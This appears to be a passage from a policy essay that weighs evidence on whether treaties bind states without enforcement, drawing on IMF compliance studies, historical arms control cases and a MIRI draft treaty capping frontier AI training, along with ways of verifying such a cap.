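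States differ from these players in ways that matter more than age or education. A player who cheated in the laboratory gained about a dollar at most, and the others learned of the overuse before the next round. No player could win so much in one round that the rest could never respond. The players also kept or broke promises they had made themselves, whereas a government may inherit a treaty from rivals it has just defeated in an election. The experiments are good evidence against the general claim that unenforced promises are only words, but they provide almost no evidence about cases where a secret breach could decide the contest.

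### Whether signing changes what states do

Treaty statistics concern real states, but researchers cannot assign treaties to states at random. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares the difficulty to a badly designed drug trial. If doctors let people choose whether to take a drug, sick people would be more likely to take it, and comparing the health of those who did and did not would mix the effects of the drug with the effects of the illness. States also choose which treaties to sign, and those that sign may be the ones that would have done what the treaty requires anyway, a difficulty researchers call the selection problem.

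The dispute has centred on Article VIII of the treaty that created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. A member that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary dealings with other countries, such as imports. The IMF does not directly reward members for accepting it or punish them for refusing. In 2000 Simmons argued that governments accept the article to reassure markets, because breaking the promise would damage their reputation.

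Simmons's data cover up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Payment restrictions were in place in 26 per cent of the yearly observations for members that had signed, and in 76 per cent for those that had not. After allowing for other measurable differences between the countries, she estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

Von Stein replied that some differences cannot be measured, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. She also found that most of the change came before the promise. The share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall about four years before signing, and dropped from 70 per cent to 31 per cent. In those four years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. The IMF urges members to remove their restrictions before they sign.

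To correct for hidden differences, von Stein estimated the decision to sign and the decision to restrict together, allowing the same unmeasured factors to affect both. She estimated the effect of signing at 13 points, compared with Simmons's 27. She concluded that the legal promise had little power of its own to constrain governments.

In their reply, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, showed that the correction explained only a small part of this difference. They ran von Stein's model with the correction switched off and then with it switched on. These are the estimates for a country in the year after it last had restrictions, together with the simple difference between all signatories and non-signatories:

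| Method | Reduction in restrictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simple difference, with no allowance for anything else | 50 |
| Simmons's original model | 27 |
| Von Stein's model without the correction | 16 |
| Von Stein's model with the correction | 13 |

The correction removed about 3.5 of the 14 points at issue. Most of the rest came from how the two models adjusted for the time since a country last had restrictions, and statisticians can reasonably disagree about that choice. The last estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from a slight increase in restrictions to a reduction of 28 points. For countries that had gone at least two years without restrictions, the estimated effect of signing in the same model was only about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

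Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's model, which used whether a country had already signed to help predict whether it would sign. They instead matched signatories with similar non-signatories, compared the two groups, and found an effect close to Simmons's original figure. But matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, so it does not fully answer von Stein's objection.

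They also argue, more persuasively, that a treaty can attract governments that already mean to comply and still strengthen their resolve when they are later tempted to stop. If a government removes its restrictions because it wants to sign, the treaty has also changed its conduct before the signature, but Von Stein's method would count that change as selection. Neither side can tell from these data how many governments removed restrictions for this reason.

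Hume's account of reputation has modest support after this dispute. The promise probably had some effect, perhaps a small one, in an area where a breach did limited harm. Whether a member keeps the promise also depends partly on how far its government has since moved left or right.

A treaty that only selects governments already willing to comply, without changing how they behave, could still be useful for frontier AI. If the race is an assurance game, a signature would reassure the other side, as long as governments planning to cheat refused to sign. Article VIII selects well because the IMF looks at what a member has already done. If governments could join an AI treaty without first opening their data centres to inspection, those planning to cheat could sign as easily as any others.

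### Which treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence on treaties of every kind. According to Steven Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, his team spent ten years going through 24,096 records from eleven databases and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. The team combined the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

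Only the treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments had intended, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Some may even have done harm. *More harm than good*, a Down To Earth news report on the findings, says the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, is likely to have increased child labour. That claim is uncertain because almost every country has ratified the convention, which leaves hardly any non-members for comparison. Countries that joined may also have started counting child labour more carefully.

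The team also asked which features made treaties more effective. Of the features negotiators control, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to improve treaties in the fields where most had failed. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a guide for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman write only that such mechanisms "could" make these treaties more effective.

This is the best statistical support for the view that promises need enforcement, but it does not show that they need a sovereign. Members of the World Trade Organization punish one another, much as Hume and Guzman would expect. Hoffman and colleagues also found signs that successful treaties work through socialisation and shared norms more than through slow legal processes. This gives some support to those who stress habit, but the poor results of treaties outside trade and finance count against any general claim that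 law binds without punishment.

Combining many studies does not solve the selection problem in each of them. Negotiators also choose which treaties get enforcement mechanisms. These mechanisms will look more effective than they are if negotiators add them mainly when governments already intend to comply, and less effective if they add them mainly when they expect cheating. Downs and colleagues would expect the second pattern, because they think deeper treaties need stronger punishment.

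The 224 studies also cover a small and uneven sample of more than 250,000 treaties. Treaties are easiest to study when some countries joined and others did not, and when governments count the relevant outcomes every year, as they do with trade. Security treaties often try to prevent rare events such as wars, and nobody can count the wars that did not happen. When nearly every country joins a treaty, as with the Montreal Protocol, researchers have few outsiders to compare with members.

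An agreement on frontier AI would be closer to a security treaty than to a trade agreement, so the average result is discouraging. But an average over many countries is a poor guide to an agreement that depends mainly on two of them. Negotiators also couldn't expect to match the success of trade treaties just by copying their enforcement clauses. An illegal tariff is usually public and does its harm gradually, and the injured country can respond with its own tariff, whereas a secret training run might be over before anyone could respond.

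## Whether arms control held where no one could enforce it

The parties to arms control agreements were usually rivals who expected each other to cheat, and nobody could force the strongest of them to comply. Historians know enough about five famous agreements to say what each side could see, how the limits ended and how the other parties responded, though these five cannot show how often arms control works.

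### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. On 6 February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the parties agreed to start building almost none for ten years.

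The treaty's ceilings were below the size of the existing fleets, according to the U.S. Navy's history of it, so most of the parties had to scrap battleships. An encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, counts 30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese capital ships, finished or planned, that had to be given up. The treaty was deep by the measure of Downs and colleagues, yet it contained no punishment for a breach.

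Japan had wanted 70 per cent of American tonnage and got 60. Its planners thought a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew Japan would accept 60 if pressed. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet.

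Spies and newspapers could count battleships well enough without inspectors, but weight was harder to judge. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and Japan's heavy cruisers of the 1920s were roughly a tenth over that limit. Italy cheated too. When its cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British dockyard could tell that she was well above the limit.

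The larger problem with cruisers was a gap in the treaty, which limited their size but not their number, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes. The navies therefore competed to build the largest cruisers it allowed. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They separated heavy cruisers from light ones to accommodate their different strategies, as EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* explains. They also put off replacing old battleships until after 1936, under an article that NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reprints.

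Many Japanese officers hated the ratio, and the new treaty made them angrier. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed it through. Japan occupied Manchuria the next year, and on 29 December 1934 it renounced the Washington treaty. EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* connects this step with Japan's turn to militarism and its dissatisfaction over parity. The Washington treaty allowed any party to end it for everyone with two years' notice, so its limits expired at the end of 1936, after a little over thirteen years in force.

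The United States, Britain and France tried to preserve some limits with a new treaty in 1936, which let them build larger ships if Japan did. When Japan refused to disclose its plans, they raised their limit in 1938 from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. By then Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Japan hid the yard so well that the American navy underestimated the ship's displacement and gun size for most of the war. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70 per cent.

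For more than a decade, the limits on battleships survived without an inspector or an enforcer, because each navy could watch the others and build more ships in response. Japan left openly and gave the notice it had promised. It had a head start, with more aircraft carriers in the Pacific than the United States in December 1941, but American shipyards soon overcame it. In a short AI race, a country that fell behind might not have time to catch up.

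### The nuclear test moratorium

In 1958 the only three countries with nuclear weapons stopped testing them without signing any agreement. The Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced in March that it would stop. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva, and Britain made a similar offer. All three hurried to test before the pause. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, and Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he decided not to resume testing.

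The promises weakened while the pause in testing continued. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse at the end of that year, saying that the United States was now free to test but would give notice first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not test for another twenty months. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in Algeria in February 1960 and three more by April 1961.

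On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever. Whether it broke a promise is debatable. It had said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers tested first. France had tested, but the United States and Britain had not resumed. Treaty negotiators would probably have settled in advance whether an ally's test counted. Governments that declared a pause in AI development would face the same question about developers in allied countries.

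Each side could detect some tests much more easily than others. A bomb in the open air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, so neither side could have run an atmospheric series in secret. A small underground explosion, however, can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. American scientists calculated in 1959 that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that this method was real, but that nobody knew how practical it was, because that depended on geology, construction and what other traces the digging would leave. Opponents of a test ban could therefore assume the conditions most favourable to cheating and call the ban unverifiable.

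During the pause, the United States came close to the limits of its own pledge. The Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran some 35 experiments on the safety of bombs, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. The US government did not count them as tests. The Soviet government might have disagreed if it had learned of them, and it had no way to check how small they were.

Preparation mattered more than secret testing. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would resume testing in the autumn, overruling the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who objected. Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva at the time. The United States held an underground test on 15 September, but it did not begin its own atmospheric series until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet series began, because its test organisation had run down during the pause.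 The detection lag was zero, yet the response took months, so the lag that matters in the earlier calculations is the time until a rival can respond.

President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium" on nuclear tests. By early 1963, as Daley recounts, Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven, and neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides could not agree on a number. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. None of the three has tested above ground since.

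The moratorium lasted two years and ten months with no treaty and no inspectors, longer than one would expect from the promises alone. The Soviet Union left on a date that suited it and gained some months of data. But both sides already had enough weapons to devastate each other, so the United States could tolerate falling behind for a while.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids its parties to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. They may keep germs and toxins for peaceful uses such as vaccines, in types and quantities that those uses justify. Whether a laboratory is legal can therefore depend on its purpose, which satellite images cannot show. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation may ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had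 a veto.

The United States had already ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because its military saw little use for such weapons. The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug industry and did some real work on vaccines. Scientists there made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make the germs resistant to antibiotics. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

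In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed more than 60 people. The United States asked for an explanation the next year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists thought this plausible. The cause stayed in dispute until the 1990s, when an American team visited the city, mapped where the victims had been on one particular day, and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

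Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. The breach had lasted nearly twenty years. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. Without inspectors, neither side could check whether the other was keeping the convention, so the Soviet scientists could not see that the United States was complying.

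The United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme when it learned of the breach. It already had nuclear weapons and little use for biological ones, so it gave up nothing important by complying alone, and its restraint is weak evidence of respect for law. It would be much less likely to hold back alone on frontier AI, which it regards as a main source of future power.

Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in 1992 to visit each other's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, largely because Russia would not open its military laboratories. The American government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The convention's members negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of drug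 companies and defensive research. Daley writes that disputes over export controls also contributed to the talks' failure.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, has inspectors. Its members must declare their chemical weapons, destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watch, and open many ordinary chemical plants to routine visits. Nearly every country has joined; Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few that have not.

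Eight countries declared a combined total of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors have confirmed that all of it was destroyed. The work was slow and expensive. Russia and the United States, which had the largest stocks, finished five and eleven years after the final deadline of 2012. Other members tolerated the delay because they could see the stocks shrinking. Chayes and Chayes would count this as the kind of delay a treaty can withstand.

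Inspectors have done much worse with weapons that governments did not declare. Libya declared its stocks in 2004, but after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities found mustard shells he had kept back. Syria is the more serious case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened to bomb. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed, but its air force kept using chlorine and sarin, according to OPCW investigators. When Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had raised about his declaration were still unresolved.

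Other states responded to Syria's breach, though unevenly. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW that had blamed the Syrian government. The OPCW's members voted in 2018 to let the organisation name offenders itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, again in 2018. None of this stopped the programme completely, even though Syria was a weak country in the middle of a civil war and the United States could attack it at little risk to itself.

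The convention's drafters foresaw that states might hide weapons. Under Article IX, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The organisation's council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. The host may cover sensitive equipment and can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors land in the country before letting them into the site.

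No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection under Article IX in almost thirty years. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors found nothing, the offender would gain an official finding in its favour and could demand an inspection in return. After someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent in 2020, 45 countries sent Russia formal questions but went no further. The United States has also weakened the procedure at home with a 1998 law that allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Negotiators of an AI treaty could easily copy Article IX, but they would have to give governments some reason to use it.

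### Strategic nuclear weapons

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, with on-site inspections to verify compliance, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The two governments also exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and told each other when they moved or converted a weapon.

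Satellite images give a fairly good count of silos and submarines, but they don't show how many warheads each missile carries. The treaty therefore relied on sampling, with each side allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts exposed its front end with the warheads under a cover that hid their design but still allowed them to be counted. The inspectors learned little beyond that number, but a side that had loaded extra warheads on many missiles would have run a high risk of discovery.

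Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The United States and Russia extended the treaty in 2021 for five years, the longest extension its text allowed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors return, complaining that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors out of the United States. On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to keep to the numerical limits. The treaty had no clause allowing suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. It responded by withholding its own data and notifications, calling these countermeasures it would reverse once Russia complied.

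The limits roughly held for several years after inspections ended. American officials reported in early 2025 that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024, though they could no longer be certain. Each side still had its satellites, and each could load more warheads on existing missiles if the other did. This supports Hume's account of promises better than Hobbes's. It also shows how trust can wear away without an open breach, since each year without inspections left both governments with older information.

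New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no answer. Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By October, *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that there was no treaty, no tacit understanding and no negotiations.

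Russia and the United States blame each other. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026) that Washington wanted to be free to use its spare nuclear capacity. The United States, according to Kommersant, refuses to limit its arsenal while China expands its own, and will accept a new agreement only if China takes part. China has long replied that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Russia wants any talks to cover British and French weapons, while France said in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, as VietNamNet also reports.

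In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). He warned that they would be long and technical. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*). Their declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and contained no limits. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin told reporters nobody would be forced to comply with it.

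The two countries with the longest experience of verified arms control thus ended the year without limits on their strategic weapons. This is a bad sign for an AI treaty that would require the United States and China to accept closer inspection than China has ever accepted for its nuclear weapons. Neither government now has to tell the other if its arsenal grows, though the lack of limits does not by itself show that either arsenal has grown.

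### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* offers an explanation of why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so they compare technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on how the equipment looks, how it is developed, where it is located and how quickly it could be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to increase as the technology gets cheaper.

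Inspectors need to look closely when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widely used, a close look will expose secrets unrelated to the treaty, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. Either problem alone is manageable, but together they put the technology in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where any inspection good enough to catch cheating would reveal more than governments can accept.

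They examined 24 weapons technologies and divided some of them into periods, which gave 29 episodes. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and spacecraft since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology became the subject of a treaty. Spacecraft had been easier to control in the 1960s, when each satellite did one simple job. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft able to repair satellites could also wreck them. The talks failed, as did two later rounds.

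Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from space rockets. A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and sites to launch spacecraft and test missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union then moved their missiles into hardened silos, while space rockets stayed on large open pads. By the 1970s the United States could tell the missiles from the space rockets by satellite, and it stopped asking for inspections in the talks on missile limits.

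The theory gives these expectations for the five cases. Vaynman and Volpe study weapons, not tests, so the moratorium row extends their reasoning by substituting earthquakes for civilian uses.

| Agreement | Can outsiders tell what is forbidden? | How widespread is the technology? | What the theory expects | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | Very, since ships are everywhere | Limits with little or no inspection | Limits on battleships without inspectors |
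| Test moratorium | In the air, yes; underground, often not | Little | Close inspection or a narrower ban | A narrower ban in 1963 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Very | No workable limits | A treaty without inspectors, and a vast secret breach |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Often not | Little in armies, very in industry | Inspection, with protection for companies | Inspection of declared sites; hidden stocks missed |
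| New START | Yes | Little | The best prospects | Verified limits for years, then none |

The theory predicts well what kind of agreement states will sign, but it explains much less about how long the agreement lasts. Missiles are the most favourable technology in the table and now have no limits, while the chemical convention, which covers a harder technology, is still in force. Japan left the naval treaty even though battleships were easy to recognise. These cases do not contradict Vaynman and Volpe, who claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when other things are equal. Their evidence is weaker on the biological convention, which they count as support because it failed to control cheating. They would also have counted the lack of any treaty as support, so this case could hardly have gone against them. They also classified the technologies knowing which treaties had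 followed, which could have biased their judgments, although they wrote down their criteria in a codebook to limit this.

### Where frontier AI would fall

In their chapter of the collection edited by Mitre and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI firmly in the dead zone. A system that plans deliveries for a company can also plan them for an army, and the switch may require only new data. To learn what a system is for, inspectors might need its algorithms and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. They consider nuclear inspections a poor model because a nuclear power plant reveals very little about a country's other forces.

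They recommend an "AI cartel" instead. The leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, by giving it digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks, and would share it only with countries that followed the same rules. Silos unintentionally made missiles recognisable in a similar way. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. The cartel could help states count each other's AI weapons, but it would not slow the development of frontier AI. A commercial developer with no military purpose could still build a system that it could not control. The proposal also assumes that rivals will reach each new stage at about the same time, so that nobody gains a decisive lead, but people who want a halt mostly fear that somebody will gain one.

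A training cap would apply to every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to separate military work from civilian work, though they would need to distinguish large training runs from other heavy computing, such as answering millions of users' requests. Daley places the computing behind frontier AI between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster of chips needs so much electricity and depends on so few suppliers that outsiders can notice it, but inspecting it could still expose military and commercial secrets.

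Vaynman and Volpe doubt that chips offer much control, since Chinese companies kept building competitive models despite American export restrictions. That is good evidence against trying to stop a rival by denying it chips, but weaker evidence against counting chips to verify an agreed cap. Inspectors would only need to know where the chips are, and states that had agreed to the cap could require manufacturers to report their sales.

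Spacecraft and rockets both changed category within about a decade, and AI may change faster. A training cap is currently closer to the naval treaty than to the biological convention because the largest sites are visible. As developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, a dangerous project could fit into smaller and more ordinary data centres. Daley notes that a system can also gain abilities when its users give it more computing time, which involves no new training run that anyone could count. The naval powers took eight years to extend their limits from battleships to cruisers. Parties to a training cap would probably have to revise it much more often, and each revision would give a dissatisfied government another chance to leave.

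## Whether a breach of an AI treaty could be seen and answered in time

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI published in November 2025. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty. But their draft has numbers, deadlines and voting rules, so readers can work out who would notice a breach, how soon, and what anyone could do about it.

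### What the draft would limit

Article IV limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use, and bans those above 10²⁴. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must show its code and data to the treaty's officials, and may start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both agreed in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. Models that existed before the treaty have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP of further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training, and anyone can download many of them.

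The ban would start below the amount of training compute that developers have already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so they limit the number of training operations instead.

Article V of the draft covers the chips and uses Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, as the unit of measure. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and must update the register every 90 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with an unregistered cluster would be very slow.

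Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and check what the registered chips were doing. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which is a form of outcasting.

A limit on compute alone would weaken every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less of it. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of about seven. Article VIII therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many unregistered sites. Research on particular uses, such as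 medical diagnosis, could continue. Each government would have to punish violations at home, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

### Who would decide and who would act

Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. A technical body below it would keep the register, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

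Suppose the United States suspects that China is hiding a data centre. It notifies China, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask the council for a challenge inspection, and China must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Inspectors could in theory be inside about six days after the complaint. But China sits on the council, and the voting rules do not bar an accused member from voting.

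| Step | Who takes it | What the United States or China could do if accused |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Any member | Give a vague answer |
| Challenge inspection | The council, by consensus | Vote against it |
| Formal finding of a breach, or a call for joint sanctions | The council, by consensus | Vote against it |
| Sanctions by one country | That country's government | Retaliate |
| Sabotage, seizure of chips or military attack | Any member with credible evidence | Defend itself or strike back |

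In the MIRI draft, one vote can stop a challenge inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention three quarters of the council must vote to stop one. The draft also requires the accused country to approve the individual inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the number.

If China blocked the council, the United States could still act under Article XII, which lets any member with credible evidence of a breach take "protective actions" without a vote, such as sabotaging a project or bombing a data centre. These actions are a last resort, and except in emergencies a member should first try measures such as sanctions. The draft justifies them as self-defence under the United Nations Charter, but the Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that a training run is one.

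The draft therefore relies on several enforcers. Each government enforces the rules on its own companies and researchers through its courts and police. The United States and China together could enforce them on almost any other country by cutting off its chips or, at worst, by force. But only they could punish each other, so between them the treaty would have to be self-enforcing.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text published on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the council 15 members. Five seats go to the permanent members of the Security Council, and the treaty's members elect the other ten. A majority can order a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. This would remove the legal obstacle, though inspectors would still need the host country to let them in. Getting those two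 states to sign would also be harder. Scher and colleagues designed the two-member council to reflect the power these states already have over AI.

### What inspectors could check now

Large data centres are the easiest part of a secret project to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders could find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. One program that detects data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

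A breach is harder to detect and answer in time if the site is hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site with 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to conceal, but that inspectors could not rule one out. Sales records help to narrow the search. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect around a million chips to be unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, but enough for a very large secret project if one government had them.

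Activity inside a declared data centre is easier to check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how ready they are for use. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill for them. In cooperative data centres, software that reads power and network use has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their training.

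Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips training a model must exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. Slow connections would therefore let a company serve its customers but not train a large new system. Better methods for training over slow connections would defeat this check, which is one reason the draft would ban research on them.

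Confidential computing can protect a developer's secrets during a check. The chip runs a program in a sealed area and produces a signed record of which program it ran, so outsiders can trust the result without seeing the data. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that others could use the method at scale now. It works well for a developer who is willing to be checked, but is much weaker against a government that has its own engineers, physical control of the chips and a reason to forge the record. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could get around the security in today's chips, so the treaty they propose would begin with inspectors on site.

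Verifying limits on AI research means monitoring people as well as machines. Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, many of which need permission more than new technology. For detecting secret projects, he ranks whistleblowers first. The American securities regulator pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, with asylum for informants and their families. For known developers, he suggests full-time auditors, like the inspectors the American nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

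Tracking researchers could expose a breach by a large organisation, because few people can advance frontier AI. Scher puts the number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could follow what many of them do and whom they work for. If a government moved several hundred of them to a secret site, someone might notice or talk.

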